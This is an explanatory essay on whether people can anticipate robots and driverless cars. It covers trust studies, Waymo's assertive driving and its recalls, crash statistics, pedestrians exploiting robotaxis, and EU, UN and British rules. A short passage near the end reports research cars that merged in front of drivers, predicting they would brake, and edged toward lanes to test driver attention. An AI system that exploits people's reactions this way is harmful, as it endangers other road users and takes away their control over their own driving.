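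Similarly, Wagner's group found that people's recorded paths through the virtual building often contradicted what they said about their own behaviour. Some people set off towards the robot's exit before turning to follow the crowd.

Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because people may follow a robot out of trust, out of politeness, or because they think the experimenter expects them to. Corrections also depend on more than trust, since people in Wang and colleagues' study made more unnecessary corrections to the better robot.

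Pagliarani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting both kinds of evidence, people's estimates and their behavior, in the same session. Researchers would ask people to estimate quantities such as how often the robot succeeds or how much contact it can safely tolerate, then subtract the measured value from each estimate. They would report overestimates and underestimates separately, because the two could cancel out in an average. They would also record how often people step in, avoid the robot unnecessarily or pull away from it.

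### Showing what a robot can and cannot do

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend several ways to give people an accurate picture of a robot's abilities, which they treat as a separate goal from making its movements easy to anticipate. They cite earlier research for some of these methods but give no figures for how well they work. The evacuation and brick experiments had other aims but offer some indirect evidence.

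**Revealing situations.** A developer can show users what the robot does in the situations where its choice matters most, because hours of routine work may reveal very little. Many learning robots estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward they expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. With $n$ possible actions, the gap between the best action and the average one is

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

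If a robot arm is moving an empty cup and its three options are worth 10, 9 and 8, the gap between the best option and the average is 1, so a poor choice does little harm. If it is carrying boiling tea past a child and the options are worth 10, −50 and −50, the gap is 40. A user who watches the second case learns much more about whether to leave the robot unsupervised. But the method depends on the robot's own estimates. A robot that hasn't learned that hot tea is dangerous would calculate no gap and leave the scene out. Users therefore also need to see conditions in which testers know the robot often fails, as Pagliarani and colleagues recommend.

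A robot can use movement to show what it is unable to do, as well as what it intends. For example, an arm that is too weak to lift a box could grip it, pull upwards, stop and let go. Someone watching could see both what the arm was trying to do and why it couldn't. If it stayed still, they might think it was broken or waiting. The attempt takes time, however, and pulling on the wrong object could be dangerous, so a robot that has already detected its limit may do better to say so.

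A robot can state how likely it is to succeed. The number helps only if it is accurate, meaning that the robot succeeds in about 90 of every 100 attempts for which it states 90%. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that the way a robot presents its confidence also changes how people use it. Verbal warnings worked poorly in the evacuation study, where people followed a robot after hearing that it had broken down. Written warnings may not work much better. Naderi and colleagues' participants had read about their robot's limits, but their trust still fell by about 20 points after a single failure.

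Drivers of partly automated cars often learn what the system can't do by watching it fail during their first few trips. Pagliarani and colleagues propose teaching a robot's limits deliberately, in a structured session where new owners experience them before using the robot unsupervised. The same session could reassure people who expect too little of the robot. For example, a hospital patient who fears its grip could choose to watch a demonstration first.

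The evacuation study suggests how such a session might fail. Its participants had, in effect, already had one when they saw the robot get lost, but they still followed it when the alarm sounded. Robinette and colleagues found that only errors during the emergency discouraged people from following the robot. In Wagner's virtual version, an earlier mistake had some effect, but 60% of people still followed a robot that led the way if no crowd was running in the other direction. A demonstration is therefore more likely to help if it resembles the situation in which the limit matters. For example, people who watch a home robot drop a sponge may still trust it with a kettle.

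Bystanders, such as hospital visitors, won't get a first session with a robot and have to judge it from its appearance and a few seconds of movement. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that makers of home robots often choose expressive faces and soft surfaces that build trust before the robot has done anything. The common set of signals they propose would show bystanders a robot's abilities and limits.

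## Should a driverless car drive the way other road users expect?

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers learn what a driverless car will do by encountering it in traffic. At first they can only assume it will behave like the human drivers they know, so a car that drives much more politely may surprise them even if it breaks no rules. Waymo's robotaxis are the largest test of this so far, because the company changed how its whole fleet drives while the cars were already sharing the streets with people.

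### From polite to "confidently assertive"

For years, Waymo's cars gave way whenever there was doubt, such as when they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car. During 2025 the company made its cars "confidently assertive", as Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, put it. He said in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

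His colleague David Margines gave predictability as a reason for the change. "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable," he told the San Francisco Chronicle, because the car then does what people expect of human drivers. SFist, which reported his comments in June 2025, said he also claimed that the change had made the cars safer, according to Waymo data that SFist had not seen.

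His argument fits the four-way stop well. A driver who arrives second expects the first car to go, and if it doesn't move, she has to work out whether it is waiting for her, waiting for someone else or stuck. The argument fits less well with some other behaviour people reported. Bindley watched a Waymo change lanes without signalling, which removes the main cue other drivers have. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn. A San Francisco resident passed on a friend's account of a Waymo that rolled through a stop, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

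Pedestrians complained instead that some cars now begin to roll at a crosswalk when the person crossing has nearly cleared the road. Marc Schreiber had just walked past the front of a Waymo when it started to accelerate, and he told Bindley that he was "taken off guard". Many human drivers do the same, so the car was behaving predictably by Margines's standard, but Schreiber and others who live around Waymos had learned to expect them to wait.

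Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of this the company intended. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, and some may have been ordinary errors that reporters noticed because they were looking for aggressive driving.

### When the law and people's expectations disagree

Ludwick's example of a conflict is a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. The law forbids crossing the line but also forbids obstructing traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

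"What people expect" can mean what they think a driver will probably do, or what they rely on a driver to do. A pedestrian in San Francisco may think that most drivers will roll through a stop sign on an empty street, and still rely on them to stop when she is about to step off the kerb. The driver behind the car and the pedestrian in front of it can also expect different things at the same moment. If the car stops fully when the driver behind expected it to roll, that driver will probably bump it, but if it rolls when the pedestrian expected it to stop, it may hit her.

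This suggests that a car can break a traffic rule to follow custom if nobody who relies on that rule is close enough to be affected. It can cross the yellow line to pass the delivery truck when the opposite lane is clear, because oncoming drivers are the people who rely on the line. It should still signal when changing lanes in traffic, no matter how many human drivers don't. The software needs good judgement to apply this rule. Cossette Drossler, the resident who told Bindley about the rolling stop, makes such stops herself when she thinks it is safe, but she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk.

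That judgement can go wrong around school buses. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so that children can cross. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend. Some of its cars then stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles that November.

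Getting out of a bus's way is normally considerate, but here the software gave it priority over a rule that children depend on. A child who steps out from behind a bus isn't watching the cars to work out what they will do. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix had failed, and that most of the violations in question came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

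### What the crash figures say

The best independent evidence on crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the regulator, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported, so the researchers read every account and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

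Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes, its rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

The table shows the crash types most relevant to whether other people could anticipate the car. The third column shows how many crashes would be expected at the human rate over the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove.

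| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Difference in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 203 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Waymo ran into the car ahead | 2 | 22 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another car ran into the back of a Waymo | 13 | 22 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

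The Waymo was the car in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, mainly because Waymos so rarely hit the car ahead. The proportion is therefore weak evidence of erratic braking. The rate at which other drivers ran into Waymos is a fairer measure, and it was somewhat lower than the rate at which they ran into one another, though the confidence interval just includes no difference.

Still, the rate for hitting the vehicle ahead fell by 91%, while the rate for being hit from behind fell by only 40%. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by watching it and keeping its distance. Whether the driver behind stops in time depends partly on how attentive she is and whether she could anticipate the braking. The smaller improvement could be because the cars brake when followers don't expect it, or because they brake well but the drivers behind them are inattentive, and we can't tell which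 from the crash counts.

The method also excluded crashes that might have been more informative. Across all the companies in the data, Teoh and colleagues found 262 front-to-rear crashes and set aside 209 of them as too minor for a police report. If a car often surprised the drivers behind it at low speed, one would expect minor crashes like these. Nobody can say whether 209 is a lot, because human drivers seldom report them.

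Other evidence shows that sudden braking happens, but not how often. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) cites workplace safety data, obtained by TechCrunch, in which at least 24 test drivers at Waymo and its rival Zoox reported injuries from abrupt braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Zoox drivers said that their cars braked hard for things that were not there. One Waymo braked so sharply for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. That stop may well have been right, but it would have startled anyone following as much as a mistaken one.

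The crash data end in December 2024, so they cover Waymo's earlier, more polite driving and not its later assertive driving. They also leave out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run without a driver. The company's own later figures show no visible harm from assertive driving. It reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in December 2025, and more recently 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

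### Why a low crash rate is not enough

People can find a car very hard to anticipate and still avoid hitting it, because they brake, swerve or wait. The car can also make up for their wrong guesses by reacting quickly. Suppose a car brakes for no visible reason once every 1,000 miles, and the driver behind stops in time 9,999 times out of 10,000. Over 10 million miles, the car would startle 10,000 drivers and cause one crash. That adds 0.1 crashes per million miles, which would be hard to notice in Waymo's total of 1.28.

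Complaints point to some of the problems that crash counts miss. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that gathered hundreds of alleged incidents, including close calls with pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, argues that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reports. He is right about crashes, but there are no consistent data on how well other road users can anticipate what the cars will do. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but their bill failed to advance.

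Researchers could collect such data without waiting for anyone to be hurt. They could show drivers, cyclists and pedestrians video clips of driverless and human-driven cars at the same real junction and ask them to guess what each car will do next, as in tests already used for robot arms. They could also count how often the driver behind brakes hard, a cyclist swerves or a pedestrian steps back, per thousand encounters with each kind of car. To test Margines's claim, they could take both measurements before and after a software release, with locals and with newcomers to the city. If assertive cars are more predictable, people should guess more accurately and make fewer of these sudden movements.

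### If people know the car will stop

A car can also be so easy to anticipate that people take advantage of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Each cell gives the pedestrian's loss and then the car's, in seconds of lost time or the equivalent.

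| | The car gives way | The car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **The pedestrian waits** | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **The pedestrian steps out** | 0, 5 | 10,000, 1,000 |

A pedestrian who waits loses five seconds whatever the car does. If she steps out, she loses nothing if the car gives way, but if it keeps going, the harm to her is equivalent to losing 10,000 seconds. Stepping out is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the car keeps going is below 1 in 2,000. She can't be that confident that a human driver will stop, because the driver may be drunk, texting or stubborn. If the car always stops, she should step out every time. A car that meets 60 such pedestrians on a trip loses five minutes.

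Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity around driverless cars. He doesn't see this as entirely bad. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university, he thinks it may push cities towards neighbourhoods built around walking, while slow trips put people off driverless cars. In its account of his work, Maclean's points out that liability gives manufacturers a strong reason to make the cars stop for pedestrians anyway.

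The argument depends on pedestrians recognising which cars are driverless, a condition The Drive takes from the same paper. If they can't, the risk of meeting a reckless human driver still deters them. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by their exposed sensors and the company's name on the side.

There is some evidence, mostly anecdotal, that people exploit the cars. Riley Rojas, an Austin woman, said in a video that she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it is not her turn, because she knows they will stop (InsideEVs, *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*). In September 2026 somebody filmed a man who hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, and he tried again. Carscoops' *PSA* notes that a Jeep got stuck behind the Cybercab and had to change lanes, so the prank also put another driver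 at risk.

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an experiment with an online driving task in which people took the right of way from a self-driving car. When the car adapted its driving to punish them, significantly fewer did it again.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried a different remedy on a real vehicle. When the vehicle and a pedestrian were due to reach the same point at the same moment, the vehicle chose between full and half speed every half-second, partly at random. It became more likely to slow as the two got closer, but the chance of slowing never reached 100%, so the pedestrian always faced a small risk that the vehicle would keep coming. Once one side had given way, the other went first.

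Each of 27 people made 20 crossings. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the 572 recorded conflicts, and the vehicle in 43%. People gave way more as the gap closed, much as the model predicts, but they behaved as if a collision were no worse than a three-second delay. They had little to fear, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second and an operator on board held a switch that could stop it. The operator had to use the switch three times. All three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if there hadn't been one.

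With the payoffs above, a car would have to keep going at least once in every 2,000 times someone steps out in front of it to deter anyone. If one person stepped out on each of Waymo's 51,000 or so daily rides in California, the cars would hit about 25 people a day. Soni and Fox suggest a milder threat, in which the car merely comes uncomfortably close. If a pedestrian minds that as much as losing ten seconds, the car would have to do it more than half the time. Pedestrians would then have good reason to make the same complaint that Schreiber made about his Waymo. Random choice also deters people by making the car unpredictable, and that uncertainty affects someone who only wants to cross safely just as much.

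Waymo's assertive style handles part of the problem better. A car that takes its turn at a stop sign is easy to anticipate and hard to exploit, because everyone knows the order. Rojas exploited the cars' habit of giving up their turn, which they can drop while staying predictable. But no acceptable policy can stop the man behind the pole, because a car that sees a person in its path must brake. That part of the problem calls for police or patience. Assertive driving also creates a risk for people like Rojas, who may pull out in front of a car that no longer waits.

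Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked by 2050. Nothing like that has happened yet, and robotaxi rides have multiplied. But Ludwick said that Waymo could not have scaled up in San Francisco with passive cars, which suggests that passive driving was enough of a disadvantage for the company to act on it.

### Cones, police officers and the freeway ban

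California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November 2026, after three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones", where people and equipment were present, and did not mention legibility or predictability. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

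On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. Because Waymo owns its fleet, a recall mainly means changing the software or restricting where the cars drive. One of the recalls covers closed freeway lanes, which Waymos had entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a permanent remedy.

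Waymo had met the problem before, on 18 May, when seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A rider that week described his car speeding through cones and past trucks with police behind it, in a post that SFist (2026) reprinted. As with the school buses, software that gave too much weight to one sensible aim could send a car across a boundary that people on foot relied on.

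These are mostly failures of the car to understand people, whereas legibility is about people understanding the car. A Waymo that clearly signalled its intention to enter a work zone would still be a danger there. At 65 miles an hour a car covers 58 metres in two seconds, so a worker who noticed it at that distance would have two seconds to understand and get clear. Many would not notice it at all, because road crews have to look at their work. They depend on the cones to keep cars out, so predictability is far more useful to them than any signal from an individual car.

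The Highway Patrol case is different because the officers were watching. They were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold everyone back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first one and staying behind the police. A driver who slows early shows the officers that he has understood. The Waymo moved onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer blocked it. Its movement was legible enough for the police to respond in time, but they would not expect it of an ordinary driver. Hogan adds that one officer sometimes controls six lanes alone and might not be able to hold back a car that keeps looking for gaps.

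The second recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

An officer directing traffic who stops a driver expects him to wait until she waves him on, even if a lorry passes between them. If a driverless car's software discards her instruction once she is out of view, she has no way of knowing, and she may already have waved the cross traffic through. She also can't tell whether a stationary Waymo is obeying her or waiting for a gap. An external display could in principle acknowledge her instruction, but it would help only if the car then kept following that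 instruction.

Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely before they return to California's freeways. A company could pass such a test on counts of incursions and collisions alone. Officers and road crews who took part could provide a second measure by saying, each time a car approached, what they thought it was about to do and whether they would turn their backs on it.

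## What do laws and standards require?

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell certain robots in the European Union will have to consider how those robots communicate what they are about to do. The duty comes from the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. Driverless cars fall under separate rules, and the clearest of these on predictability is a British draft that Parliament has yet to approve.

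### The duty to communicate planned actions

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation lists the health and safety requirements for machines. Point 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking into account at least seven principles.

The last principle, (g), applies "where relevant" to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Manufacturers should adapt such a machine to "respond to people adequately and appropriately", for instance through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. They should also make sure that it informs operators of its plans, for example its next action and the reason for it, in a way that operators can understand.

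The machine must respond to people but must communicate its plans only to operators. Annex III defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. If a humanoid hands out cups on a hospital ward, the nurse who gives it jobs is an operator. A patient who takes a cup from it probably isn't, and a visitor in the doorway certainly isn't. The tea-maker who works beside a robot arm without controlling it probably isn't one either.

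So the duty is strongest towards the people who need it least, because operators often know the robot's intent already.

The principle doesn't require a particular channel of communication. A curved reach might count as communication, but a movement can't show why the robot is acting, so a manufacturer who wants to cover both examples will need words or a display. A message on the nurse's tablet could satisfy the wording even if nobody else on the ward saw it.

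### Stress, warnings and limits on movement

Point 1.3.7 is wider, requiring manufacturers to prevent both dangerous contact with moving parts and the psychological stress that interacting with the machine may cause. They must adapt these measures to people who interact with the machine and to people who only share a space with it. CEN-CENELEC's *Main changes between Annex I of machinery directive 2006/42/CE and Annex III* (2023), a guide for the committees that write European standards, lists this passage as an addition to the old directive.

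The passage isn't limited to operators, so it can protect the hospital visitor. But it doesn't mention predictability or signals. If an arm's sudden movements frighten people, the manufacturer could make the movements easier to anticipate, slow the arm down, or put it behind a fence.

Point 1.2.1 also helps people predict, if only roughly, what a machine will do. A machine must not start unexpectedly, and the control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act outside its "defined task and movement space". Somebody who knows where that space ends can stay out of it without having to interpret the robot's movements.

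Under point 1.2.2, the operator must be able to check that nobody is in danger before the machine starts, or the machine must be unable to start while somebody is in danger. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning by sound or light, and people must have time to get clear or stop it from starting. The warning lets bystanders know that the machine is about to start, but not where it will go.

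### Which robots the duty covers

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Most learned policies stop changing after training, and on a narrow reading principle (g) would not apply to robots that run such fixed policies. *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, by the product-testing company Intertek, favours a broader reading, in which a model with fixed parameters may still count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs.

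The duty doesn't seem to cover an arm with an ordinary hand-written planner under either interpretation. Yet arms of that kind produced the functional motion that people in the tea study found so hard to read. The duty depends on how engineers made the robot's behaviour, which is a poor guide to how well people can follow it.

The Machinery Regulation excludes equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, and household appliances for domestic use that already come under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. These exclusions matter for humanoids, since theme parks already use them and homes may be next. The regulation would presumably still cover a general-purpose humanoid that a theme park rents. Whether it covers a home humanoid is less clear, because it doesn't define "household appliance".

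The rules are also weak on software updates. If an update removes a pause that a co-worker has learned to rely on, the change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for new protective measures. A manufacturer's own planned update therefore doesn't count. However, the original risk assessment must cover hazards from the way a self-evolving machine is meant to develop, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them at the time of sale.

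The European Union amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 but did not change the wording of points 1.1.6 and 1.3.7. The amendment moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out, the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in June contains a further amendment on digitalisation and common specifications.

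### What robot standards measure

Laws of this kind state an aim and leave the details to technical standards. A manufacturer who follows a recognised European standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirement the standard covers. According to EUROGIP, no such standard dealt with AI under the Machinery Regulation as of August 2026.

The international standards for robots are older and more concrete. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and a new edition came out in 2025. It protects people working close to a robot mainly through limits on speed, distance and contact force. ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people outside factories, and its revision extends to service robots more generally.

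A limit on speed or force is appealing largely because an inspector can check it with an instrument. But passing that check doesn't show that people can anticipate what the robot will do. The straight reach and the curved reach could both stay within the same limits, yet one of them would still leave the tea-maker guessing which cup was next.

This gap matters more for robots that must balance actively, the subject of ISO 25785-1. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely by cutting the power to its motors. A two-legged robot would fall over if it did that, so it may have to take a step, crouch or sit down first. People nearby need to know which movements to expect when the robot stops, and they can't learn this from a speed limit.

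### Rules for driverless cars

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these rules, Regulation 185 is the version for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It will bind every country in the underlying agreement that hasn't objected or opted out, under the procedure the United Nations (2026) set out in July. The British government expected it to take effect in early 2027.

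The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads that it can do the whole driving task. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* includes signalling in that task, so a car that changes lanes without indicating, as one Waymo did, would be hard to defend.

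The car must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. This requirement bears indirectly on predictability and would seem to rule out the most timid driving. In April 2026 Britain proposed guidance clarifying that ordinary interactions, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn across traffic, don't count as disruption, even if other drivers have to adapt their speed.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group listed external displays and remote assistance among the matters that the first version of the UN rules on automated driving doesn't address. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the requirement for clear guidance to users but says it is also important to consider how automated cars will interact with conventional ones.

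The UN forum has separately discussed lamps to show other road users that automated driving is switched on. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would require the lamps at the front and rear and allow them at the sides. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the proposed colour, turquoise.

Such a lamp would show a pedestrian that software was driving, but not whether the car was about to stop. That could still be useful, because she would know whether to draw on her experience of driverless cars or of human drivers. The lamp would also make driverless cars easier to recognise, and so easier to exploit.

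### The British draft

The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft safety principles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Principle 5 says that a self-driving vehicle should behave predictably, acting in ways that make sense to other road users and using suitable signals to make its intention clear to them. The first part corresponds roughly to predictability and the second to legibility, and both cover everybody on the road, not just the car's users.

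The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The transport secretary must "have particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, but Principle 5 will not be a pass-or-fail test. The secretary could in theory approve a car that did well on the other nine principles and badly on this one.

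The draft is also relevant to the dispute over whether a car should imitate human drivers or follow the law. Under Principle 1, vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Under Principle 10, any comparison with human drivers should use drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules. A company would therefore struggle to justify a car rolling through a stop sign by arguing that local drivers do the same.

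The government left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the framework can deal with it better. So Principle 5 is about what people can understand while the car is moving, and explaining well after a crash why the car acted as it did wouldn't satisfy the principle.

### What a manufacturer would have to show

The table sets out what each rule asks for.

| Rule | Predictable behaviour | A signal | For whom |
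|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.6(g) | Not mentioned | Yes, of planned actions | Operators |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.3.7 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Anyone who shares the space |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.2 | Not mentioned | Before starting, if other safeguards are impossible | People in the danger zone |
| UN Regulation 185 | Indirectly, through the rule on disrupting traffic | Ordinary vehicle signals; displays left for later | Other road users |
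| British draft, Principle 5 | Yes | Yes, of intention | Other road users |
| Proposed UN marker lamp | No | Of status only | Other road users |

The maker of the hospital humanoid would have to assess the risk of stress and dangerous contact that its robot could cause on a ward. If principle (g) applies, the maker would also need some evidence that nurses understand what the robot communicates. However, the Machinery Regulation doesn't specify how many nurses should understand it, how soon, or how to find out. Manufacturers must put machine-learning systems that perform safety functions through a special approval procedure, but the software that makes the robot's reach readable would seldom perform such a function.

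The essential requirements also allow for the state of the art, so a machine that can't fully meet one of them with existing technology must come as close as possible. This gives manufacturers a lot of latitude on comprehensible communication, which researchers can measure only roughly. Authorities can still order a manufacturer to fix or withdraw a machine that turns out to be dangerous, even if it complies with every requirement.

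For cars, the closest thing to a test is expert judgement. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing them with drivers good enough to enter examiner training. An examiner can spot a car that brakes for no reason or signals late, but she is a trained observer paying full attention, and a child at the kerb may read the same car differently.

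Draft UN guidance on automated vehicles says that when tests involve other road users, those people should represent a broad range of real behaviour, and it encourages manufacturers to justify how many they use. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the guidance sets no score for how well these people should be able to anticipate the car. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, analyses the parallel UN text for countries such as the United States and describes that text's performance requirements as general and qualitative.

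The British government considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it, mainly because early deployments will be too small to give statistically meaningful results. This objection is sound for crashes, because a 100,000-mile pilot would produce about 0.4 crashes at the rate the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for human drivers in American cities.

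The objection is much weaker for Principle 5, because regulators could test predictability with video clips. If 400 people each watched one clip of a car approaching a junction and 80% correctly guessed what it would do, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The government's other difficulty, choosing a fair benchmark, would remain, and none of these rules makes anyone responsible for deciding whether 80% is good enough.

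## Should being anticipated be an objective in its own right?

Suppose a hospital buys a humanoid robot that never hurts or delays anyone, but nobody on the ward can tell what it will do next. Someone who values anticipation only as a way to prevent harm and delay would see nothing wrong with the robot. Someone who sees anticipation as a requirement separate from safety would say the robot fails. One could also think the hospital owes people a machine they can anticipate because they have to share the ward with it.

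### Anticipation as a way to prevent harm

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, treats clear movement as something that good planning ought to produce by itself. Her group had been adding an incentive to communicate to their robots' objectives. She writes that transparency "should be a consequence of solving the interaction problem well". She describes the robot and the person as two players in a game, each acting on a reward of their own. In a simplified version, the robot picks the movement $\xi$ with the lowest expected cost:

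$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_h P(h \mid \xi)\, C(\xi, h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible reaction by the person, $P(h \mid \xi)$ is the chance of that reaction if the robot moves along $\xi$, and $C$ measures how bad the outcome is. The formula has no term for legibility, so a confusing movement scores badly only if it makes a reaction with a bad outcome more likely, such as the person putting a hand in the wrong place.

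A planner like this would exaggerate its motion only when that helps. For example, if it minimised the time to finish the tea order, it would choose the curved reach when the person's share took six seconds and the straight reach when it took three.

*Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* supports the idea experimentally. A humanoid reached for a coloured button, and a person pressed a button of the same colour as soon as they felt sure which one it was going for. The robot was rewarded only for finishing the joint task quickly and correctly. Over sessions with 30 people, its movements became more legible, and movements it had learned with one person were also more legible to others.

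However, this reward measured the time of someone whose task depended on the robot. A visitor standing in a doorway has no button to press, so the same reward would not account for her. Dragan also acknowledges that nobody can compute a full solution to the game for realistic tasks, and that people don't make decisions by solving such games. Engineers still add clarity by hand, as *Legible Shared Autonomy* did in June 2026.

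A good model of people's reactions can also help a robot to exploit those reactions. Dragan's group gave a simulated car a model of how other drivers respond to it, because cars that treat people as obstacles may never merge. The car sometimes merged in front of a driver because it predicted she would slow down. In related work, a car edged towards a driver's lane to find out whether the driver was attentive enough to brake. A driver who brakes in time is unhurt, so a model that counts only injuries would record no harm.

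Defenders of this approach can reply that a full model of harm would include the driver's alarm and her loss of control over her own driving. But if "harm" covers everything people lose when they can't anticipate a machine, designers still have to measure anticipation, as part of harm rather than as a separate objective.

### Anticipation as a requirement beside safety

Pagliarani and colleagues think a trustworthy robot needs three properties. Safety keeps physical risk within limits. Behavioural intelligibility combines predictability and legibility. Perceptual alignment means people have an accurate picture of what the robot can do. They want developers to report the three as a profile instead of a single score, so that a low contact force can't make up for confusing movement.

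Their measure of contact safety shows why they keep the properties apart. The safety margin is

$$\rho_F = 1 - \frac{F_c}{F_c^{\max}}$$

where $F_c$ is the contact force and $F_c^{\max}$ is the highest force allowed in that situation. If the limit is 100 newtons and the arm presses with 40, the margin is 0.6, whether the patient saw the arm coming or not.

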